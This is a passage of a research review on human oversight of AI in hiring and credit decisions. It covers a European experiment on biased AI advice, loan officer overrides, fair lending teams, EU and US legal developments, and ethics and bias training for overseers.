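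|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Chosen with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Recommended by the generic AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |

The professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and access to an AI did not improve their choices. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI. The generic AI's advice was more profitable, which gave participants who wanted to avoid discrimination a small financial incentive to discriminate. But the researchers had trained the models on the same 528 applicants, and both AIs would probably have been less accurate with new applicants.

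Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in their choices fairly high, at about 3.3 out of 4. They received no feedback between decisions, so they could not discover that the AI was doing better than they were.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, attributes the result to algorithm aversion. That may give the participants too much credit, because it implies that they preferred their own judgment to the AI's. Without AI, their choices were only loosely related to anything they could see about the applicants. One step up in income, education or interview score raised an applicant's chance of selection by only about 3 percentage points. Some participants may have been guessing, since age and income reveal little about how fast a person can add.

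### How advice that people mostly ignored still changed the outcome

Without AI, participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference came from human resources staff, who on average had said beforehand that they favoured men. Bank staff showed no significant preference.

The gap between women and men disappeared with the fair AI but shifted to women's disadvantage with the generic AI, mainly because of male participants' choices. Female participants' choices changed less.

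Advice with so little influence could reverse the bias because the original bias was also small and the generic AI nearly always pushed in one direction. As a rough illustration, if its advice lowered the chance of choosing the woman by 5 percentage points, 54% would become 49%. No single participant would notice a change of that size in 12 decisions. An employer that checked only whether its staff accepted the AI's advice too readily would find that they followed it about half the time, and might conclude that they were resisting its bias.

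German participants still favoured German applicants when they used the fair AI. The generic AI reduced Italian applicants' chances further, although the report gives conflicting accounts of whether it influenced German or Italian participants more.

Participants who had expressed a stronger preference for women or Italians were also more likely to choose them, and this effect was about the same size in all three conditions, with or without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and accepted the generic AI's advice more readily when it matched them. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the AI and the person's preferences have separate effects that add up. A participant who preferred men would then agree with the generic AI more often, even if its advice influenced them no more than it influenced anyone else.

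The researchers also tested whether an unbiased AI might help a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man 6, and the recruiter will choose the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. With an accurate AI, the recruiter sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the recruiter might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, since preferences had no more influence with an AI than without one. But this was a weak test, because people who mostly ignore an AI's grades cannot use them to discriminate more precisely.

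### Telling people about the bias

Participants who used the generic AI rated it as no less fair than others rated the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them about its bias and tested whether they understood. How much participants said they had relied on the AI also did not predict whether they had followed it. Employers should therefore be wary of using questionnaires to find out whether overseers are resisting a biased system.

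Public summaries from EU Policy Lab, the Commission unit that ran the study, can give different impressions of the result. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow advice from either AI. Both are accurate, but the second could suggest that professionals usually accept biased advice, which they did not do in this experiment.

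### Loyalty to the employer

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each. They asked each person to think aloud while choosing between applicants, then revealed the AI's grades and explained how it had been trained. Seven of the interviewees later joined group discussions.

When discussing bias, many interviewees distinguished between their own prejudices, those of their organisation and those of society. But they generally saw themselves as representatives of their employer and did not think it was their place to challenge its priorities. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German participant asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, then answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Another said that whether to favour certain characteristics depended on company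 policy.

The interviewees had the skill to recognise unfairness, but they wanted above all to serve the employer. Their problem is therefore closer to a lack of fitting intentions, one of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. An employer can produce this attitude without asking anyone to discriminate. If it sets targets for profit or speed but does not tell staff when to reject the AI's advice, a loyal employee may conclude that fairness is someone else's responsibility.

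The evidence for this obstacle is limited. Interviews with thirteen volunteers cannot show how common the attitude is, and in the questionnaire the professionals as a whole gave fairness slightly more weight than efficiency. On average, they also thought it was rarely acceptable to choose an applicant by gender or nationality. Loyalty to an employer cannot directly explain the choices in the experiment either, because participants earned money for themselves and had no employer to please. The interviews show what may happen at work, which the experiment did not test.

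Interviewees also wanted guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override an AI, and feedback on whether their earlier decisions had turned out well. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI. In the larger sample, 71% said their company had a diversity policy, but such a policy may not help a loan officer decide what to do about a doubtful score.

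### Why others copied the AI and these professionals did not

In the American résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants' choices closely followed a moderately biased AI. At least four differences between the experiments could explain why the European professionals behaved so differently, but these explanations are conjecture because neither experiment varied these features to see which mattered.

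A warning about bias cannot be the main reason the Europeans ignored the AI, because those who had the fair AI ignored it just as much. The warning is still the most obvious difference between the studies, since Wilson and colleagues did not tell participants that the AI was biased. Showing the Europeans how the AI weighed each characteristic may have mattered more. Someone who thought income was irrelevant to adding numbers could see that the AI counted it, which was a reason to distrust the AI. The Europeans had also stated their own preferences first, which may have made them less willing to defer to the AI.

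The task probably mattered too. The American participants could use the AI's advice as a tie-breaker, but the European applicants differed in age, income and interview score, which gave the European participants other grounds for choosing. These participants may also have doubted that any AI could predict honesty or skill at arithmetic from such details. Several interviewees questioned the AI's ability to judge an interview.

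Incentives are a less convincing explanation, because participants stood to earn more by following the better adviser and still did not follow it. But the amounts were small. A human resources participant would have earned about 84 cents more on average by following the generic AI, and about 22 cents more by following the fair AI. Without feedback, participants also could not learn that the advice was worth taking.

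The last possibility is that the participants were professionals, who may trust their own judgment more than members of the public do. Other research gives this only limited support. Wrong advice clearly misled the human resources staff tested by Cecil and colleagues. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites evidence that even experienced recruiters who are sceptical of AI may accept its inconsistent recommendations.

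Low use of advice also occurs outside this experiment and among non-professionals. *Man and machine* (2026), which reviews research on algorithmic advice in criminal justice, describes a laboratory study in which the advice changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases. It also describes judges who followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, though they would probably have reached many of the same conclusions without it.

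### What training can do about misplaced loyalty

Training can correct the belief that fairness and the employer's interests are always opposed. Discrimination is illegal under EU law, as Gaudeul and colleagues point out, so an employee who allows it may expose the company to legal claims. A course can also explain that rejecting a biased recommendation is part of the overseer's job, not disobedience.

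Staff could then practise the situation the interviewees described. For example, a trainer could give a loan officer an AI recommendation that disadvantages Italian applicants and a manager's instruction to favour "safer" customers. The officer would have to decide whether to follow the recommendation, then write down the reason and raise the problem with the right person. Exercises meant to strengthen moral judgment may help people recognise such a conflict. This one would also teach them what to do next, although nobody has yet shown that it would change behaviour at work.

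Training would probably achieve little if the employer punished people for using what they had learned. Only the employer can decide that a loan officer may override a score without a manager's permission, that the time this takes won't count against their targets, and that a particular person must respond when they report a pattern in the scores. A written rule would also reduce the conflict of loyalties. If company policy requires staff to disregard a score that depends on nationality and reassess the applicant, an employee who does so is being loyal to the company.

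One interviewee said their employer treated the AI's assessment of a loan as a recommendation, which staff could depart from for a good reason, such as something they had learned from talking to the customer. This gives staff real authority, but it can also allow prejudice to affect decisions, because their impression of a customer's credibility may reflect the customer's nationality or accent. The rule therefore has to specify which reasons are acceptable and who may use them.

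### The researchers' recommendations

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear guidelines on when to override an AI, bias training for overseers and regular audits of the decisions people make with its help. They also want employers to record and review overrides, in case staff are using them to favour particular groups. The EU Policy Lab adds that decision-makers should receive data on their own performance and possible biases.

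The experiment gives good reasons to audit final decisions. Testing the AI alone would have shown that the fair version ignored nationality, but not that German participants using it still favoured Germans. Reviewing only the overrides would also miss part of the problem, since the generic AI's harm came from advice that people accepted. Reviewers could instead examine a random sample of both overrides and acceptances.

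Feedback is harder to provide than the interviewees may have hoped, because banks and employers never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. Banks do learn whether their borrowers repay, but often only years later. Staff can still see how often they choose applicants from different groups, and they can practise on past cases with known results.

The researchers drew on the interviews, a workshop of AI fairness experts and another of Commission policymakers to develop these recommendations. They did not test whether any of the recommendations would make decisions fairer or more accurate.

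The tasks were also far from ordinary hiring and lending. Recruiters don't normally choose staff by guessing who can add fastest. Interviewees said that income was a strange thing to consider when hiring, and that they would normally want a CV or more information about a borrower's circumstances. They found the AI's grades too coarse and its explanations not detailed enough. The 55% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often professionals would follow an AI at work. The experiment gives stronger evidence that telling professionals an AI discriminates may not make them less likely to follow it.

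## Credit decisions: loan officers and fair lending teams

The bank staff in the Commission's experiment each made 12 choices between pairs of strangers. A real lender decides on thousands of applications, and overseeing those decisions involves two jobs. A loan officer reviews single applications and needs to understand credit and people's circumstances well enough to recognise when the system's recommendation does not fit the applicant. A fair lending team compares results across groups, which requires knowledge of statistics and discrimination law, and it needs enough influence to get a model changed.

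### What loan officers add in Germany

The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin studied how people and automated systems share decisions on German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The other interviewees included representatives of the credit agency SCHUFA and the German financial regulator.

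The lender's system combines its own data, such as income and account history, with an outside credit score, and displays the result as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should refuse it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the case goes to a risk analyst, who can consider other information and decide largely independently of the system.

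Front-desk staff can see the credit score but have no authority to decide clear cases, according to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025). They can start a manual process, though, when the application form cannot capture someone's situation. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Another recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that became possible after a colleague suggested processing it manually.

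In these cases, the officer must be able to notice what the form leaves out and find out whether it matters. Rechecking the score would not have helped the man with severance pay, because the system had processed its data correctly.

The yellow light might not have helped him either. It flags cases in which the system is uncertain, but missing information can also lead the system to give a red light with high confidence. His application would then reach someone with the authority to approve it only if a front-desk employee noticed the problem. Someone who applies online may have no employee to do this.

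Discretion can also hurt applicants. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound business because an earlier customer in the same sector had defaulted. A financial researcher described a lender that would refuse a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even if everything else looked good. Nobody can check a gut feeling against the file, and it could easily reflect prejudice.

Many staff did not understand the system they were using. The interviewees' systems mostly followed rules set by management and did not use machine learning. Yet some employees who worked closely with them called them AI, and even some experts greatly overestimated what they could do. An officer who believes a system has learned from millions of borrowers may wrongly assume it can take parental leave into account. HIIG recommends regular technical and procedural training, especially for risk analysts.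 Züger and colleagues also suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and keep everyone informed about how it works.

The EU AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act's duty to assign competent overseers may not cover loan officers who use such systems.

### Do overrides improve lending?

The German interviews show what staff think they add, but not whether their decisions are better than the system's. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, measured this at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. After an AI assesses an application, a loan officer usually meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The officer then makes the final decision on the loan and its terms.

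For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit from the officers' decisions with the profit the AI's recommendations would have produced. The officers increased profit in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced it by about 0.5% of the amount borrowed.

Officers did better when their notes recorded information that is hard to put into a model, such as a borrower's supply chain, family support or the explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were deciding late on a Friday, when they may have had a weekly target to meet. They also made worse decisions when the borrower's industry was unfamiliar and in the half-hour before dinner. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation than either the officers' incentives or their extra information.

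In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults when evaluating officers. Afterwards, extra information helped more and most conflicts of interest did less harm, but complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because the officers had more to think about. A lender that wants better overrides therefore has to consider targets and workloads as well as training.

These results cover only approved loans, so they cannot show how often officers wrongly refused people. The AI had recommended refusal for 61% of the loans, and the company had brought officers back partly because the AI was rejecting too many applicants.

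*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a field experiment on loan evaluations, reports more favourable results. Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, and that people improved on it by correcting a small number of mistakes. They did best when they overrode it mainly when its reasons seemed to contradict one another, while frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

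Some evaluators could see the main reasons behind the algorithm's recommendations. This hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but their disagreements were more often right. They rejected fewer people who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default. In signal detection terms, this looks like a gain in sensitivity. Explanations did not have this benefit in the hiring experiments by Cecil and colleagues. Loan evaluators may have benefited because they could check the stated reasons against facts in the file.

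Two other experiments seem to conflict on how useful people are. Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 lenders that used a machine-generated credit assessment, mostly to decide how much credit to give business customers. Those with more freedom to depart from it reduced their credit risk more, on average. But *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared algorithms with human underwriters in car lending and found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithms only on simple, low-risk loans.

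The results are compatible if cases can be hard for two different reasons. Some are hard because the data lack an important fact, which a person can supply. Others involve many interacting numbers, which the machine is likely to weigh better than a person would. Officers therefore need to learn to tell these cases apart, and to be wary of overriding a system just because a case looks difficult.

### Whom do overrides favour?

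An override can make money and still be unfair. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (2026) examined a bank in Peru that automatically offered loans to business owners whose scores were above a threshold and sent the rest to a loan officer. The researchers compared women and men close to the threshold and found that women fared worse when an officer decided.

Better information may reduce such bias. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at an Asian microloan company in which evaluators made more accurate and less gender-biased decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Lu and Zhang attribute this to evaluators engaging more deeply with the case and rethinking their first view.

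Bias can also enter before the credit decision. Loan officers are expected to help applicants describe their situation, and they may help some applicants more than others. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, cite evidence that minority applicants in the United States are more likely to complete a mortgage application when they have a minority loan officer.

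### A pattern no single file reveals

Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's approval rate divided by the men's is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. At the men's rate, 18 more women would have received loans. But the lender refused 58 women, and a woman's file doesn't show whether she was one of the 18. The lender may have given a plausible reason for every refusal, such as high debts or a short credit history.

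Suppose ten loan officers each review ten men and ten women, and each approves about six of the men and four of the women. Even an officer who remembered every case could not tell this difference from luck. Ethics training would not help, because an officer who sees one file at a time never sees the pattern. Monitoring all the officers' decisions together can reveal it, but only if the person doing so knows or can estimate which group each applicant belongs to.

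If men and women had the same chance of approval, a gap this large across all 200 applications would occur only about 1% of the time. The lender should therefore investigate, but the gap does not prove discrimination.

Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with low debts and 30% of those with high debts, regardless of sex. If 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have low debts, it will approve 45 + 15 = 60 men and 18 + 24 = 42 women. The whole gap comes from the difference in debts. The fair lending team still has to ask whether debt predicts default well enough to justify the rule, and whether another rule would work as well with a smaller gap.

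Such factors explained most of the gap in refusal rates between Black and white mortgage applicants in the United States in 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After accounting for credit scores, debts, loan size relative to property value, automated recommendations and other risk factors, Bhutta and colleagues found a remaining gap of about 2 percentage points. An influential study from the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points. Even the 2 points may overstate unequal treatment, because the gap was larger at stricter lenders, which probably considered risks the researchers could not see.

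A gap in credit decisions can be unjust even when factors such as credit scores explain it. Low scores may partly reflect discrimination elsewhere, for example in employment. Bhutta and colleagues also point out that lenders' stricter standards may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the default risk.

### How fair lending teams work

Banks in the United States have looked for such patterns for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people about this work. By main role, 11 were engineers, ten worked for outside firms or other third parties, seven were lawyers and seven were regulators. Several had worked in more than one of these roles. The sample included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators.

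Every interviewee who worked for a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated unit. Such a unit typically examines a new model in stages:

1. It rates the model's risk. Models that decide who gets a loan or at what price receive the closest examination.
2. It reviews the inputs for protected characteristics and their proxies. Some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of variables, where red means banned and yellow means that the variable needs further analysis.
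3. It compares the model's results across groups, often using a ratio like the 0.70 above. Most lenders do not record applicants' race except for mortgages, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses.
4. If the gap is too large, it looks for a less discriminatory model that predicts about as well.

The last step varies widely. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model, a method several considered inadequate for complex AI. A few described building thousands of alternative models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original. One lawyer's institution often did not test standard credit models because it was confident it could justify them.

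Fair lending teams generally advise on models but cannot block them. An executive may launch the original model anyway and accept the legal risk. Interviewees described constant arguments about how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow the gap between groups. Some modellers objected to a change in the sixth decimal place of a performance measure. One interviewee asked why lenders would tolerate a 2.5% or 5% loss in performance as a model aged, but not accept one to reduce discrimination. Team members therefore need to be persuasive. One lawyer asked colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what they were doing.

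Secrecy inside the bank makes the work harder. Many lenders do not let modellers see applicants' race or even the results of fairness tests, for fear that they will put race into a model. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another left a job partly because of this separation. Some lenders now let modellers run limited tests that show the size of a gap but not anyone's race.

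The study shows that legal pressure can lead firms to create teams and routines, but it does not show how much discrimination these prevent. Some interviewees said their firms mainly wanted documents that would satisfy a regulator. Teams also concentrated on race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics, such as age.

### Monitoring the overrides

The tests described in these interviews apply to models, but a lender also has to examine what its staff do with a model's recommendations. Suppose that the approvals in the earlier example came about as follows:

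| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| System recommends approval | 55 | 45 |
| Officers refuse despite the recommendation | 3 | 6 |
| Officers approve despite a recommended refusal | 8 | 3 |
| Final approvals | 60 | 42 |

The system's recommendations have a ratio of 45 / 55, or 0.82. The ratio falls to 0.70 after the overrides, so a team that tested only the model would miss much of the gap.

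The two kinds of override need separate checks. Officers approved 8 of the 45 men whom the system would have refused (18%), but only 3 of the 55 women (5%). They refused 5% of the men and 13% of the women whom the system would have approved. With so few cases, the team would need more data before drawing conclusions. Meanwhile, it could read the files to see whether officers had accepted an explanation, such as a temporary loss of income, from a man but rejected it from a woman.

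The team should also check how the loans turned out. If officers' extra approvals default more often than other loans, the officers may be too lenient or may be favouring people they know. Refused applications produce no repayment record, so wrong refusals are harder to find. Lu recommends setting rules for when staff may override an algorithm and regularly reviewing how overrides affect both wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

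### The American retreat from disparate impact

American lenders now have less reason to maintain fair lending teams. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that examinations by regulators, rather than lawsuits, were the main reason for their work. Regulators can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a group without justification. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a 2025 memo that it would no longer examine or pursue lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone.

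The CFPB then removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Two non-profits and two fair lending consultancies have sued to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027.

Lenders still have some reasons to look for gaps. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Intentional discrimination also remains illegal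 nationwide, which gives lenders a particular reason to monitor overrides. Officers who excuse a problem for one group but not another may be treating people differently on unlawful grounds.

The greater danger is probably that lenders will keep these teams but shrink them or have them do less. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty could create legal risk, presumably because the results could become evidence against the lender. But a bank that stops testing loses the chance to correct the problems those results would have shown.

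### The SCHUFA ruling and the reviewer's authority

European law focuses instead on whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered how the article applies to SCHUFA, which had supplied a score to a lender that then refused a loan (case C-634/21).

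SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could lose their protection, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent, and it must have safeguards. Züger and colleagues read the ruling to mean that a process remains automated if a human reviewer merely accepts the system's recommendation. The case concerned the agency, but a lender that relied on such a reviewer would take a considerable legal risk.

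To make a real difference, a reviewer has to know what the score measures, which facts it omits and how its data may be wrong. They also need other evidence, such as payslips, and the authority to reach a different result. A German front-desk employee who has to follow a red light lacks that authority. A risk analyst who reassesses a yellow case can make a difference, but only by doing more than looking at the score again.

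The court did not say how much reliance is too much. Lenders should not respond by giving officers a quota of recommendations to override, since rejecting good ones to prove their independence would make lending worse. A record of the additional facts an officer considered would be better evidence of independent judgment, including when the officer agreed with the score.

A later ruling (C-203/22, 2025) requires companies to explain an automated decision so that the person can understand which of their data were used and how, and providing only a formula is not enough. An officer who handles a complaint therefore needs to understand the score well enough to explain it in plain language, and the credit agency has to give the lender enough information for that explanation.

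The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further by letting borrowers ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay. They can obtain an explanation, give their own view and request a review. The man with severance pay could use this right to explain how he would manage until his pension began, but it would help him only if the reviewer had the authority to approve his loan.

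## Training in ethical reasoning

A reviewer with the authority to reverse a credit refusal must also notice that the refusal may be unfair, decide what fairness requires, and be willing to act. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest that people who oversee such decisions may need training in ethical and moral reasoning. That phrase covers several abilities, and a course can improve one without improving the others.

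### Noticing, judging, wanting and acting

The psychologist James Rest set out a four-component model of moral behaviour in 1983. Narvaez (2017) treats the components as skills that people can learn, progressing from novice to expert. The table shows what each component would require of someone overseeing a hiring system that gives low scores to applicants who have taken career breaks. It also shows how researchers have measured each component in dental students.

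| Component | What the overseer does | Measure used with dental students |
|---|---|---|
| Moral sensitivity | Notices that the scores may disadvantage mothers | Raters' scores for responses to an ethical sensitivity test |
| Moral judgement | Works out whether the scores are unfair and what to do | A judgement test before and after the ethics curriculum |
| Moral motivation | Puts fairness ahead of speed or a manager's approval | A motivation test before and after the curriculum |
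| Moral character | Raises the problem and persists when colleagues object | Performance on eight practice cases |

An overseer can fail at any of these. The bank and human resources staff who told the Commission's researchers that they deferred to their employer could recognise unfairness, but their motivation was weak.

*The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) compared the four measures in 385 dental students. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.34. Even at 0.34, differences in one ability account for only about 12% of the differences in another. The true links may be somewhat stronger, because raters disagreed about the sensitivity scores and the researchers had to have 120 students' work rescored. Still, an employer cannot assume that someone who reasons well about a dilemma will notice one at work.

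### The Defining Issues Test

The best-known measure of moral judgement is the Defining Issues Test, which Rest developed in the 1970s. People read short dilemmas, each followed by 12 considerations, and rank the four they find most important. These earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, with the most important earning 4. The main result, the P score, is the percentage of points that go to "postconventional" considerations, which appeal to principles by which someone could criticise a law or custom, rather than to self-interest or existing rules. Five dilemmas give 50 points in total, so a person who gives 20 of them to postconventional considerations scores 40.

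According to the Online Ethics Center's *Defining Issues Test (DIT and DIT-2)*, teachers usually give the test before and after an ethics course. *The defining issues test and the four component model* (Bebeau, 2002) reviewed research on professional education and found that students' moral judgement stops improving during professional school unless they are taught ethics. But most of the studies measured only moral judgement.

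The test has two drawbacks for overseers. It supplies the considerations, so it cannot measure whether someone would have thought of them unprompted. It also favours reasons that go beyond existing rules. A recruiter who rejects an AI system's score because the law forbids sex discrimination has an excellent reason for doing so, but that reason may add nothing to their P score.

Bebeau points out that validated measures exist for all four components and that other professions could adapt them. Adapting them takes work because each profession faces different moral problems. Maxwell et al. created their own test of ethical sensitivity for teachers because they found few suitable tools apart from the Defining Issues Test.

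### A moral exercise, step by step

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, describe training designed specifically for oversight. They took the idea from monastic communities of the first millennium, whose members made decisions by listening closely to themselves and to one another. The full version has five steps:

1. **Introduction.** The moderators describe an AI application and ask participants to draw on their experience and personal judgement more than their technical skill.
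2. **Private notes.** Each person writes down the risks they see and chooses the most important one, then does the same with recommendations. They write by hand, and the worksheet has room for only a few sentences.
3. **Reading aloud.** Participants sit in a circle and read out what they wrote without explaining it. The others write it down as faithfully as they can.
4. **Choosing someone else's idea.** Each person picks another participant's recommendation and reads it aloud, again without comment.
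5. **Group ranking.** Participants reread their notes, looking for isolated ideas as well as popular ones. Small groups then shortlist the two recommendations they most agree on and write a third, which may combine several. The moderators count the overlaps between the groups' lists to produce a ranking.

The ban on comments prevents anyone from dominating the discussion. It also discourages people from preparing a reply while someone else is speaking.

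Thirteen employees of an Italian digital services company tried the full exercise for four hours in July 2024. They discussed a virtual assistant their company was testing, which used internal documents to answer questions. They worried that it would repeat outdated information and that people would talk to their colleagues less. There was strong agreement that a committee from several disciplines should monitor the assistant's quality. The company used a report of the results when developing the assistant further.

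In a questionnaire, the employees rated their comfort during the exercise at 4.8 out of 5 and its success in stimulating ethical reflection at 4.2. They gave a 5 to the statement that practising one's moral abilities is useful in their profession.

Twenty researchers at an AI ethics workshop and 15 students at a German university tried shorter, 90-minute versions without the group ranking. Both groups considered AI tutors. The researchers often used stock phrases such as "human in the loop", which Crafa and Scantamburlo think may show that they were only partly engaged with the problem. The company's employees, whose own work the assistant would affect, wrote more personally about their hopes and fears. This suggests trainers should use cases from the participants' own jobs.

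None of the pilots had a control group, and none measured whether participants oversaw AI systems better afterwards. The ratings come from 13 people, and Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated all the sessions themselves. They acknowledge that the effect on participants is hard to measure.

The task also differed from much of an overseer's work, because participants listed a system's risks and suggested safeguards but did not have to accept or reject any outputs. The exercise may therefore be better suited to people who plan oversight or review whole systems than to people who judge individual outputs, such as a recruiter screening 300 applications.

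It could also reveal whether employees feel free to speak. Some of the company's staff thought the reading round put everyone on an equal footing, while others were uneasy about having people of different rank in the room. An employee who won't read out a concern in front of a manager is unlikely to raise one about a live system.

### Judgement as a habit

Crafa and Scantamburlo object to treating oversight as one more procedure. They argue that organisations add a person to an automated process because they want someone to use discretion, but then describe that person's job as a series of steps, much like an algorithm. They borrow the historian Lorraine Daston's distinction between rules that people follow mechanically and rules that serve as models to adapt to each case. Adapting a rule includes recognising exceptions, such as the German loan applicant living on severance pay.

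In virtue ethics, good judgement is a habit that people build through repeated practice, so reading a list of principles or attending a single workshop cannot create it. Crafa and Scantamburlo therefore want moral exercises to become a regular activity. They ran their own pilots as one-off sessions, so they could not test whether repetition helps.

Practice can also build bad habits, as when a recruiter approves hundreds of recommendations without opening a file. Airport screeners learn immediately whether they missed a planted weapon, but a moral exercise has no set of correct answers to check against, so a group could overlook the same thing every month. Judgement can also get worse when people are tired, as seems to have happened with the Chinese loan officers. This is a good reason to keep some fixed checks, such as written job criteria, and to train judgement for the cases they do not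 fit.

### What ethics courses achieve

There is more evidence on ethics teaching in business, medicine and research, but it is not very encouraging. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* combined the results of 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. A later meta-analysis, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know*, found that focused workshops for professionals were especially effective. It also found considerable problems with many of the measures used to judge success.

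Few studies can show whether the benefits last. Of the 26 studies of medical ethics teaching in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, 11 had a control group, five described random assignment, and eight tested people again months or years later. Only one combined a control group with tests before the course, after it and at a later date.

Results also depend on what a study measures. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which analysed 75 effects from 30 studies, concludes that researchers should examine different learning outcomes separately. This fits Rest's model, because a course might teach people the rules without making them more willing to enforce them.

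Practising with people may help more than studying cases on paper. In one experiment described in *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity*, nursing students who interviewed actors playing patients gained more moral sensitivity than students who analysed written cases. Other methods in the review had mixed results, and the studies used questionnaires, which cannot show how nurses treat patients.

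Ethics training can backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that its intervention failed and seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise what they did. It also cites evidence that such training can make people overconfident about handling ethical problems, and suggests that reforming institutions may work better. An overconfident overseer could be particularly hard to correct, because they would see little reason to have their decisions checked.

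### Changing implicit bias and changing behaviour

Bias training often aims to weaken the unconscious associations that psychologists measure with tasks such as the implicit association test. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Most of the studies concerned relations between social groups, while others covered topics such as addiction and phobias.

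Giving people a goal or motive to reduce their bias worked best on these tasks, lowering scores by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size would leave the average participant showing less bias than about 61% of people who had not taken part. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, may have inflated these modest effects.

Behaviour changed less. Procedures that directly weakened an association changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, which Forscher and colleagues call trivial. Procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour more, by 0.39, but had no clear effect on implicit scores. Across the studies with suitable data, changes in implicit scores did not explain changes in behaviour, although weak measures could have hidden a link. A better score on an implicit task is therefore not good evidence that a recruiter now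 makes fairer decisions. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, taking such a test first did not detectably reduce the AI's influence.

This research provides little evidence about long courses. Only about 7% of the samples had a measurement after the first session, and 3% received training over several sessions. About 82% consisted entirely of university students, and fewer than one in five included a behavioural task. Whether months of practice could change people's habits remains largely untested here too.

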